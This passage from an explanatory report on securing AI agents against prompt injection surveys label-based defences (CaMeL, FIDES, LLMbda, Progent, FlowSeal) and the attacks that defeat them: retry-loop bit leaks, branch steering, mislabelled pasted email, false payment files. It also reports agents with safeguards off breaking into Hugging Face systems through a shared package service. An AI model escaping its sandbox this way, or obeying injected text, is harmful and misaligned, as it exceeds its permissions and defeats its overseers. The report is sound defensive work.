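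Dongol points out a weakness in relative security. Suppose an agent's plan is to read an outsider's guess at a secret code and reply whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole code. The agent is still relatively secure, because for any two possible codes, the outsider could have told them apart by guessing one of them. But guessing the code could have taken many attempts, while the injection reveals it at once. Dongol therefore defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which this agent fails because the matching message to the reference agent can't depend on the secrets.

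The standard also takes the plan as given. If the plan sends the payroll file to a stranger, an injection that does the same adds no further disclosure. Someone still has to decide how much the plan may disclose, but they can check the plan against that limit on the reference agent, where injections have no effect. Dongol proves that if the reference agent stays within a limit on disclosure, a relatively secure agent does too.

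Tightening an agent's permissions can make it fail Dongol's standard. If the plan sends a secret to an outsider and an injection also puts the secret in a web request, the agent passes because the plan already reveals the secret. If the company then blocks the plan's message, the web request counts as an extra leak and the agent fails, though it discloses no more than before. An agent that isn't allowed to make any calls passes but is useless, so a company should test separately whether the agent can still do its job. It also needs another safeguard against injections that delete files or make payments, because the standard covers only leaks.

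### Implicit flows

An implicit flow occurs when a secret affects what a program does without the program copying the secret anywhere. An agent that sends a 1 or a 0 depending on a secret leaks information in this way. CaMeL catches simple cases, such as a program that sends an email only when an account balance is high, because it checks the condition as well as the message.

Garby and colleagues found a less obvious case that CaMeL misses. Suppose a variable "rich" starts as true and public, and the program changes it to false only if the balance is below some threshold. When the balance is high, the program skips that change. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so "rich" remains public even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A later message that depends on "rich" passes the check. J. S. Fenton described this problem in the 1970s. It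 affects any monitor that examines only the current run, because such a monitor can't label an assignment that never happens.

One remedy is to stop a program whenever it would change public data because of a secret condition. Garby and colleagues apply this rule to an agent's conversation. If a secret determines whether the agent sends the model another prompt, the software does not add that prompt to a conversation labelled public. Otherwise the conversation's label would depend on the secret.

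But stopping a program can itself reveal a bit, since whether it stops may depend on the secret. Most guarantees in this field tolerate a leak of about one bit per run. In CaMeL, the label-checking interpreter sits inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure, and nothing tracks labels in that loop. Garby and colleagues show that the bit from each attempt can therefore add up over repeated runs:

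information revealed in k runs ≤ k bits

Twenty attempts could be enough to reveal a six-digit code, just as twenty yes/no answers were. CaMeL censors error messages, which reduces what passes from one attempt to the next, but without a formal guarantee. To close the gap, a developer has to put the retry loop inside the part of the system that tracks labels, as Garby and colleagues do, or limit the number of attempts.

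AgentDojo is unlikely to reveal either weakness because it doesn't measure what an outsider could infer from the agent's behaviour, so an agent could score perfectly and still leak information in both ways.

### The LLMbda theorem

Garby and colleagues built their programming language, LLMbda, so they could prove a form of noninterference for every agent written in it. Each value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Code that the model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so an attacker who influences the code can't use it to remove that label. The proof for FIDES covers only one kind of agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable proof.

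The theorem has to allow for models that choose their words at random and for programs that never finish. It therefore compares probabilities. Suppose two inputs look the same to an observer because they differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible outcomes for the two inputs. They need not add up to 1, because some runs may not produce an outcome. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists such that:

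μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every outcome, and the total of ω is at most 1

This means μ and ν could become equal if more of the runs finished. Suppose that, with one secret, an agent answers "yes" in 90 per cent of runs and doesn't finish the other 10 per cent. With another secret, it answers "yes" in 80 per cent, answers "no" in 10 per cent and doesn't finish the other 10 per cent. Adding the larger figure for each answer gives 90 + 10 = 100 per cent, so the agent meets the condition. For an agent that always answers "yes" with one secret and always "no" with the other, the total is 200 per cent, so it fails.

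The theorem also limits how well an observer can distinguish the two secrets from the answers. The statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average probability that a run doesn't finish:

distance(μ, ν) ≤ (unfinished with μ + unfinished with ν) ÷ 2

In the example, both sides equal 10 per cent. If an agent always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

The same theorem applies to integrity labels, where it means that an attacker's text can't affect any result that still has a trusted label. This covers payments and deletions, which relative security leaves out. A second version of the theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't weaken the protection of confidential data, whatever text the attacker supplies.

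Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified both versions. Garby and colleagues also used Lean to write the interpreter that runs their agents, and proved that it behaves as the theory describes. Their proof therefore applies to the code that runs the agents, while proofs of this kind often cover only a design. The result still assumes that the model's responses follow the probabilities in the theory.

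The guarantee also does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes, so placing the verified interpreter inside an unverified retry loop would bring back the problem found in CaMeL. It depends on developers labeling every source correctly and putting a suitable check on every sensitive tool. If a developer labels the payroll file public, the software can publish it without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also does not rule out releases that the developer's policy permits, such as those Prudentia allows after an endorsement.

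The theory also assumes that all data sources are inside the program. For the benchmark, Garby and colleagues wrote simulated bank tools in LLMbda itself. A real bank or mail server can change between calls and respond to what the agent does. They list the lack of a more general model of such interactions as a limitation to address.

The theorem also doesn't determine which disclosures a company should allow. Free times labelled secret would still need to be declassified before the calendar assistant could send them to an outsider. Costa and colleagues are therefore still partly right that noninterference is too restrictive, although LLMbda makes each exception explicit in the program, where a reviewer can find it.

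### The fence theorem

Dongol's main positive result is a theorem about fences, which are rules that take tools away from an agent when it reads untrusted text, as with the web tool in the email summariser. The theorem applies to agents that follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. Such an agent is relatively secure, and also meets the uniform version of the standard, if the software revokes every tool that an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read and never gives those tools back.

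The proof compares the agent with its reference version step by step. When the model follows an injection, the software blocks the resulting call and nothing visible happens, so the reference agent can match this by waiting. When the agent returns to its plan, the same step either goes ahead in both versions or fails in both, so the outsider learns nothing extra. Isabelle/HOL, another proof-checking program, has verified the argument.

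Several of Dongol's examples show why the conditions are necessary:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The fence closes by the first untrusted read | An injected call sends private data from the agent's memory before the fence closes |
| Revoked tools don't come back while old text is in the context | An earlier email makes the agent send a later report |
| Each injected instruction causes only one tool call | An injected program replaces a value that the plan later sends |
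| Outsiders can't see refused calls | An error message reveals whether Alice has enabled a private setting |

The one-call condition excludes some realistic attacks. If an injected program puts a secret in the variable that holds a planned reply, the plan sends the secret, and the fence can't block the sending tool because the plan needs it. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes solves this if the fence also covers attempts to read more data.

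The theorem also assumes that neither secrets nor the software's refusals affect when the model obeys an instruction. It covers an outsider who sees the content and order of messages, but not one who measures exactly when they arrive. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must not keep obeying injections forever, or the plan would never continue.

The theorem does not cover tools whose replies depend on the request. For example, it does not cover Anna's hotel search if an attacker controls the search engine, because the attacker could read her query and tailor the results to it.

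A company can restore tools for the next task if it starts a new session that clears everything the model retains from untrusted text. In Dongol's model of the attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, a new session clears the conversation and restores the tool that loads images, but loading the saved memory puts the attacker's instruction back into the context. The theorem applies again if the software treats the memory as untrusted and closes the fence when the agent loads it.

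Like the trusted-action policy Dongol compares it to, a fence can block a reply that the user wants. A company can reduce this problem by choosing narrower tools. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent has a separate mail tool for each recipient, and the fence leaves it only the tool for the recipient Alice named.

Dongol's theorem doesn't cover agents that choose every step as they go. Such an agent has no plan fixed before it reads untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Examples are the ordinary agent loop in Codex and the payroll manager's agent when she asks it to deal with her unanswered email. A fence might still protect these agents, but Dongol's proof doesn't establish that. LLMbda's theorem can cover such an agent if someone writes the agent in that language, though the agent's context label may then block much of its work.

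### Branch steering

Fixing a plan in advance still leaves an attacker some influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's protection as control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The program may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one runs, which the paper calls branch steering. For example, an email may determine whether CaMeL creates a calendar event.

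How much protection control-flow integrity gives depends on what the program's branches can do. If there are only two branches and both are harmless, it may not matter that an attacker can choose between them. But a program can have a branch for every available tool, like the one CaMeL's planner wrote to follow the instructions in a file. That program can satisfy control-flow integrity while the file's author chooses among all the tools. A company should therefore check what each branch could do if an attacker selected it.

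Control-flow integrity can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. Each agent used CaMeL with no additional policies on its tool calls. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. As a result, an injection in the database made the third agent email job applicants' details to an outside address.

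This failure doesn't depend on that arrangement. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data violates control-flow integrity if its agents can freely pass tool results to one another as instructions. To prevent this, they split each request between agents into a trusted instruction and a separate set of labelled values, which the receiving planner can pass to tools but can't read.

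## Whether the limits hold when untrusted text meets sensitive data

A proof about labels depends on its assumptions, and a company that relies on labels has to make those assumptions true in its own systems. The case for label-based limits has five premises:

1. Software labels all data correctly at its source.
2. No later step drops a label.
3. Code that the model can't influence checks every tool call that sends data out or takes an action.
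4. The policy in that code allows what the user wants and blocks what she doesn't want.
5. Whatever the agent may still send or show is harmless.

If all five conditions hold, an instruction hidden in an email can't make the payroll manager's agent do harm, whatever else the agent has read. Researchers have made the most progress on keeping labels attached and checking tool calls, because these are software properties they can test and sometimes prove. Labeling text correctly at the source also depends on how staff handle it, and no proof can establish what a user wants or whether a summary will mislead her.

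### Wrong labels at the source

Labelling software usually assigns labels based on where text is located. GitHub's labels would therefore mark a customer's email as trusted once a support engineer pasted it into an issue in a private repository. Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to delete a file and publish the repository's code. After the agent reads the issue, its context should be labelled (untrusted, private), but the location rule labels it (trusted, private).

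| Tool call | Rule | Correct label | Label from location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | Trusted action | Blocks | Allows |
| Publish the code | Trusted action or permitted flow | Blocks | Allows |
| Publish the code | Trusted action and permitted flow | Blocks | Blocks |

The looser rule for outgoing data accepts a trusted context as sufficient, so the wrong label allows the leak. Requiring both policies still prevents the leak, because copying the email didn't change who may read the code, but it doesn't prevent the deletion.

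Most systems also trust everything the user types, even though it may include text pasted from a stranger. In a June 2026 review, Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS. They concluded that none specifies well enough how to assign labels in a real system, for example when one message contains passages from several people. They expect deployments to fail at assigning labels.

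Better records of origin would help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or code from an authenticated maintainer, might justify looser labels, but it also warns that a signature shows where something came from, not whether it is safe. For example, the engineer's issue could have her valid signature even though a stranger wrote the dangerous passage.

Confidentiality labels can be wrong too, such as when a detector misses a sensitive file. The AgentDojo tests of FIDES provide little evidence about either kind of error, because the researchers assigned the labels themselves. A company could reduce the risk by treating as untrusted any place where staff paste outside text, such as support tickets and shared notes, though this would increase label creep.

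### Labels lost along the way

Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, a very ordinary operation, CaMeL labels the result as trusted. An attacker's account number could therefore be inserted into the sentence "Please pay the invoice to this account", and a policy that requires a trusted message would let it through.

This is an error in one interpreter, and its developers could fix it. But it is easy to miss even in a careful design, and so are the implicit flows that CaMeL doesn't track. LLMbda's theorem is the best evidence that software can preserve labels, but it doesn't cover software outside LLMbda's interpreter, such as a mail server that stores a message without its label.

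FIDES leaves some flows untracked by design to keep the agent useful. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer can't tell from a single run whether a value passed through an intended exception or leaked.

Other systems don't use labels, so they don't have to preserve them. Progent, for example, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules, and developers can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent. Narisetty and colleagues point out that software that checks calls this way can't detect how the model turned a stranger's text into an argument. If the rules allow payments to any supplier, Progent can't distinguish a supplier the user named from one named in an injected instruction. A labelled loop can make that distinction because it treats every argument as influenced by everything in the context.

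### Rules that the model applies itself

A company could write its policy into the model's instructions instead of into code. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) tests a strong version of this approach from an earlier project called SPR. When someone requests personal information, the instructions require the model to follow a fixed procedure: check who is asking, seek consent from the person concerned and wait for a genuine reply.

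The procedure leaked 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of the sensitive items under the attacks it was developed to resist. Three new attacks raised this to between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent without using prompt injection. They presented the disclosure as ordinary collaboration, made the agent reveal facts through what it left unchanged, or separated the request from the place where the agent disclosed the data. The procedure failed because the model started the checks only after it recognised a request for information, and the attacks didn't look like requests.

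The paper's own system, FlowSeal, makes its first checks in code. It labels protected records with their owners and tracks which ones the agent has read. Before any tool call that writes or shares data, an interceptor looks up the recipient. It allows trusted recipients and refuses blacklisted ones. For anyone else, FlowSeal uses its checker, the separate model that compares the proposed text with the protected records. In 105 simulated scenarios, each run three times, FlowSeal reduced leakage under the three attacks to between 0.5 and 2.3 per cent.

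The paper also removed or altered parts of FlowSeal to find out which ones mattered. These are the results for the collaboration attack and for a separate set of harmless tasks:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure alone | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| FlowSeal without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| FlowSeal with a checker that always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
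| FlowSeal with a checker that always blocks | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The interceptor ensures that the check runs, but a model still decides the result for unfamiliar recipients. FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where the checker wrongly returns "safe". The paper also excludes prompt injection from its threat model, so the low leak rates don't show how the checker would handle text written to attack it.

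FlowSeal also withheld too much. When the data's owner was willing to consent to a legitimate request, FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7 per cent of the items it should have shared, compared with 61 to 86 per cent for four of the other defences. It asked for consent less often than they did.

Ordinary software computes FIDES's labels and checks each call, so the paper's criticism that the model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement is unfair. Narisetty and colleagues also classify FIDES's check as deterministic. The FlowSeal tests didn't include FIDES, so they provide no evidence that the new attacks would defeat it.

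A fair criticism of FIDES is that the developer has to identify every tool that can reveal information. For example, an agent can disclose a fact through its choice of which line to delete from a shared document, though the deletion may not look like sending data. If the developer applies the permitted-flow policy only to messages and uploads, that policy could fail to block the deletion. The trusted-action policy would still block it if that policy covers edits and the software has labelled the outsider's document untrusted.

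### Checks that miss a route

Code can enforce a rule reliably and still leave a way around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were working on internal evaluations with some of the models' safeguards turned off, and no outside attacker directed them. Their sandboxes restricted direct connections to the internet, but the agents could use a shared service that supplied software packages. That service made outside requests on their behalf, and its writable storage let supposedly separate runs communicate.

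A policy limited to the agents' direct connections would not have covered this route. A company therefore has to include shared services when it lists the ways data can leave. It also has to test the checks themselves, since an ordinary coding error in Copilot (fault CW1226324) let labelled email through.

A check's effectiveness also depends on how it reads a tool call's arguments. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four kinds of check on 33 harmful tool calls, many of which were variants of the same attack with differently written arguments. A list of permitted tools would have allowed 27 of the calls, simple checks on the arguments 18, and more careful ones 6. The strictest check, which limited each call to what the user's task required and tracked confidential data, would have allowed one.

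They then ran the strictest check with two small open models. One model requested the attacker's tool call in 64 per cent of its 156 attacked runs, and the other did so in 84 per cent of its 156. The check let the call through in only 1.3 and 7.7 per cent of runs, respectively, so it provided most of the protection. However, the attacks were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the defence.

### Attackers who study the defence

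Tests with fixed attacks have overstated how well defences work before. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which try to make a model resist injections or try to detect them. In the original tests, attack success was near zero for most of the defences. When attackers could adapt to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Narisetty and colleagues argue that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES should also be tested against adaptive attackers, although deterministic code is probably harder to defeat than a detector.

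The first experiment tested Progent with an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. The whole experiment was repeated three times. The adaptive attack targeted Progent's weakest component, a language model that can extend the list of permitted actions during a task. The attack presented the harmful action to that model as a necessary part of the user's work.

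| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one, but it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its reassuring wording, meant for Progent's model, also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. The Workspace results provide no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. With Progent, task completion under attack also fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

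The results are encouraging for Progent but don't establish how well information flow control would work. Progent doesn't track where data came from, and the experiment didn't include an attack that used only permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

A larger test in October had less favourable results. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing software or setting up a server, and hid instructions in the files and other text the agents read. They wrote 56 attacks and tested 19 models. Without defences, an average of 19.6 per cent of the attacks compromised the agent, according to a language-model judge.

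They then added Progent-style and CaMeL-style controls to agents running on five of the models and tested each version on up to 200 combinations of task and attack.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
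| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither control clearly reduced attack success for any model. The only change larger than the margins of error was an increase in attack success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Progent also cut task completion by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which Nguyen and colleagues measured it.

Nguyen and colleagues are right to limit this conclusion to their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, because both differ from the original systems. Progent was built for separate tools with named arguments, but these agents write free-form shell commands, and a single command can read a file, change it and send it somewhere. The researchers therefore had to break each command into parts and compare them with a list derived from the user's task. Their version of CaMeL still fixed the policy before the agent read anything untrusted, but it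 left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. The agent read the attacker's text and chose its next command in the same context, which the original CaMeL is designed to prevent.

The measure of attack success may also understate the benefit of these two controls. The judge looks for signs that an injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions, so it may count a blocked attempt as a success. By contrast, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count a forbidden action as a security violation if software stops it before it runs. The reported results for the two controls don't separately count attacks that caused harm.

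Some of Nguyen and colleagues' other defences did much better. A written warning to ignore instructions in data, repeated after every step, reduced the attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. The larger version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, reduced it from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent. But Meta-SecAlign was one of the twelve defences that adaptive attackers had broken, and their attacks on it succeeded 96 per cent of the time. These defences are useful against ordinary attacks, but a company shouldn't rely on them alone to protect its payroll data.

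*INFUSE* shows that adding a command filter to an agent with broad shell access doesn't reproduce CaMeL's protection. To test that protection, researchers would need to run the full CaMeL system, or a labelled agent such as FIDES, against attackers who know how the defence works.

### Tasks that untrusted text must drive

Suppose the payroll manager tells her agent, "If this email is a meeting request, book it." Her request requires the sender's text to influence the calendar, so a policy that never lets untrusted text cause an action would make the task impossible.

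Her request didn't say whether strangers or only colleagues may book her time, or whether the agent may invite other people, so a more permissive policy must specify both. Suppose the policy lets the agent fill any free hour but not send invitations. Even if the software enforced this policy perfectly, a stranger could fill her afternoon with invented meetings. The policy would also block an invitation she wants sent, such as when a genuine client asks her to include a colleague.

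*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* turns this into a condition for a correct policy. Let N be the instructions in ordinary language and P the formal policy. For every action a and every state s the system can reach:

P allows a in s if and only if N allows a in s

Nobody can check this condition directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Words such as "sensitive" need definitions, and a model that compares N with P can make mistakes. Existing systems that translate instructions into policies typically use a language model without verifying the result. The paper proposes restricting the form of the instructions or the policy to make checking more reliable. For the calendar, this could be a settings page where the manager chooses who may book her time, during which hours, and whether the agent may invite others.

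Narisetty and colleagues say that no principled account yet exists of which tasks of this kind anyone can secure. The few attacks that succeeded against LLMbda show why such an account matters. Garby and colleagues paired 16 AgentDojo banking tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models:

16 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 attacked runs

Only two attacks succeeded across the 1,296 runs. However, 873 of those runs used attacks that a fixed plan alone would generally defeat. The other 423 runs test the labels and policies better, and two successes among them is still a very low rate.

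Both successes involved the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The attack succeeded in two of three runs with GPT-5.2 and in none of the six runs with the other two models. The overall success rate of 0.15 per cent would therefore be a poor guide to the risk for a company whose agent regularly pays invoices from files.

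The LLMbda agent could make the payment because Garby and colleagues let its programs endorse selected untrusted data. Without endorsement, the software blocks both the attack and the genuine task. When they removed endorsement with the other two models and ran no attack, one model completed 30 of 48 tasks, down from 36, and the other completed 26, down from 31.

The remaining failures of four systems fall into two different cases. CaMeL and LLMbda failed on payments directed by a file. CaMeL's other failure came from quoting hotel reviews, as did TACIT's only failure and one of the successful attacks that FIDES's developers discounted. Garby and colleagues instead argue that all four systems failed on the same cases, and that this suggests a limit on what information flow control can do.

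A company could limit the damage from a false payment file by allowing payments only to accounts it has already verified, up to a fixed amount. An attacker could still trigger a wrong payment, but only to a known supplier. A stricter payment policy would not help with the hotel quotation, which involves no forbidden action.

### Harm without a forbidden action

Tool checks control what an agent does, but people also act on what it tells them. An attacker's email can make a quarantined model write a summary that leaves out a warning, exaggerates a supplier's record or invents a deadline. FIDES would label that summary untrusted but could still show it to the user. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their goals. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents write more of the text that people rely on.

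Aljumaily and colleagues found the same gap with their strictest check in place. In a simulation where the model always obeyed the attacker, 23.1 per cent of attacks still succeeded. These attacks used permitted tools to mislead, for example by writing a false report or adding a fraudulent link to an email the user had authorised. More checks on arguments wouldn't help, because the arguments were of a permitted kind.

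Aljumaily and colleagues put the average harm at 0.69 out of 10. But their scale gives every file write a severity of 3, even if the file contains false information. A false report about a pump or a patient could do enough damage to warrant a much higher score.

In the same simulation, requiring a person to approve such actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced attack success from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent. The simulation assumes a reviewer who starts out catching 90 per cent of harmful actions, whereas the human testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The tasks differed, but the gap is large enough to make the simulated benefit doubtful. Judging whether a report is true may also take longer than judging whether a command is safe.

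The software could at least show which parts of an answer came from outside and link to the original text. Suppose a stranger emails the payroll manager, pretends to be an employee named Maria and says her bank account has changed. The agent summarises the message as "Maria has a new bank account", and the manager updates the payroll system herself. No salary data has left the company and no tool call has broken the policy, but Maria's next salary will go to the attacker. A note that the email came from an unfamiliar outside address might prompt the manager to call Maria on the number already in her file.
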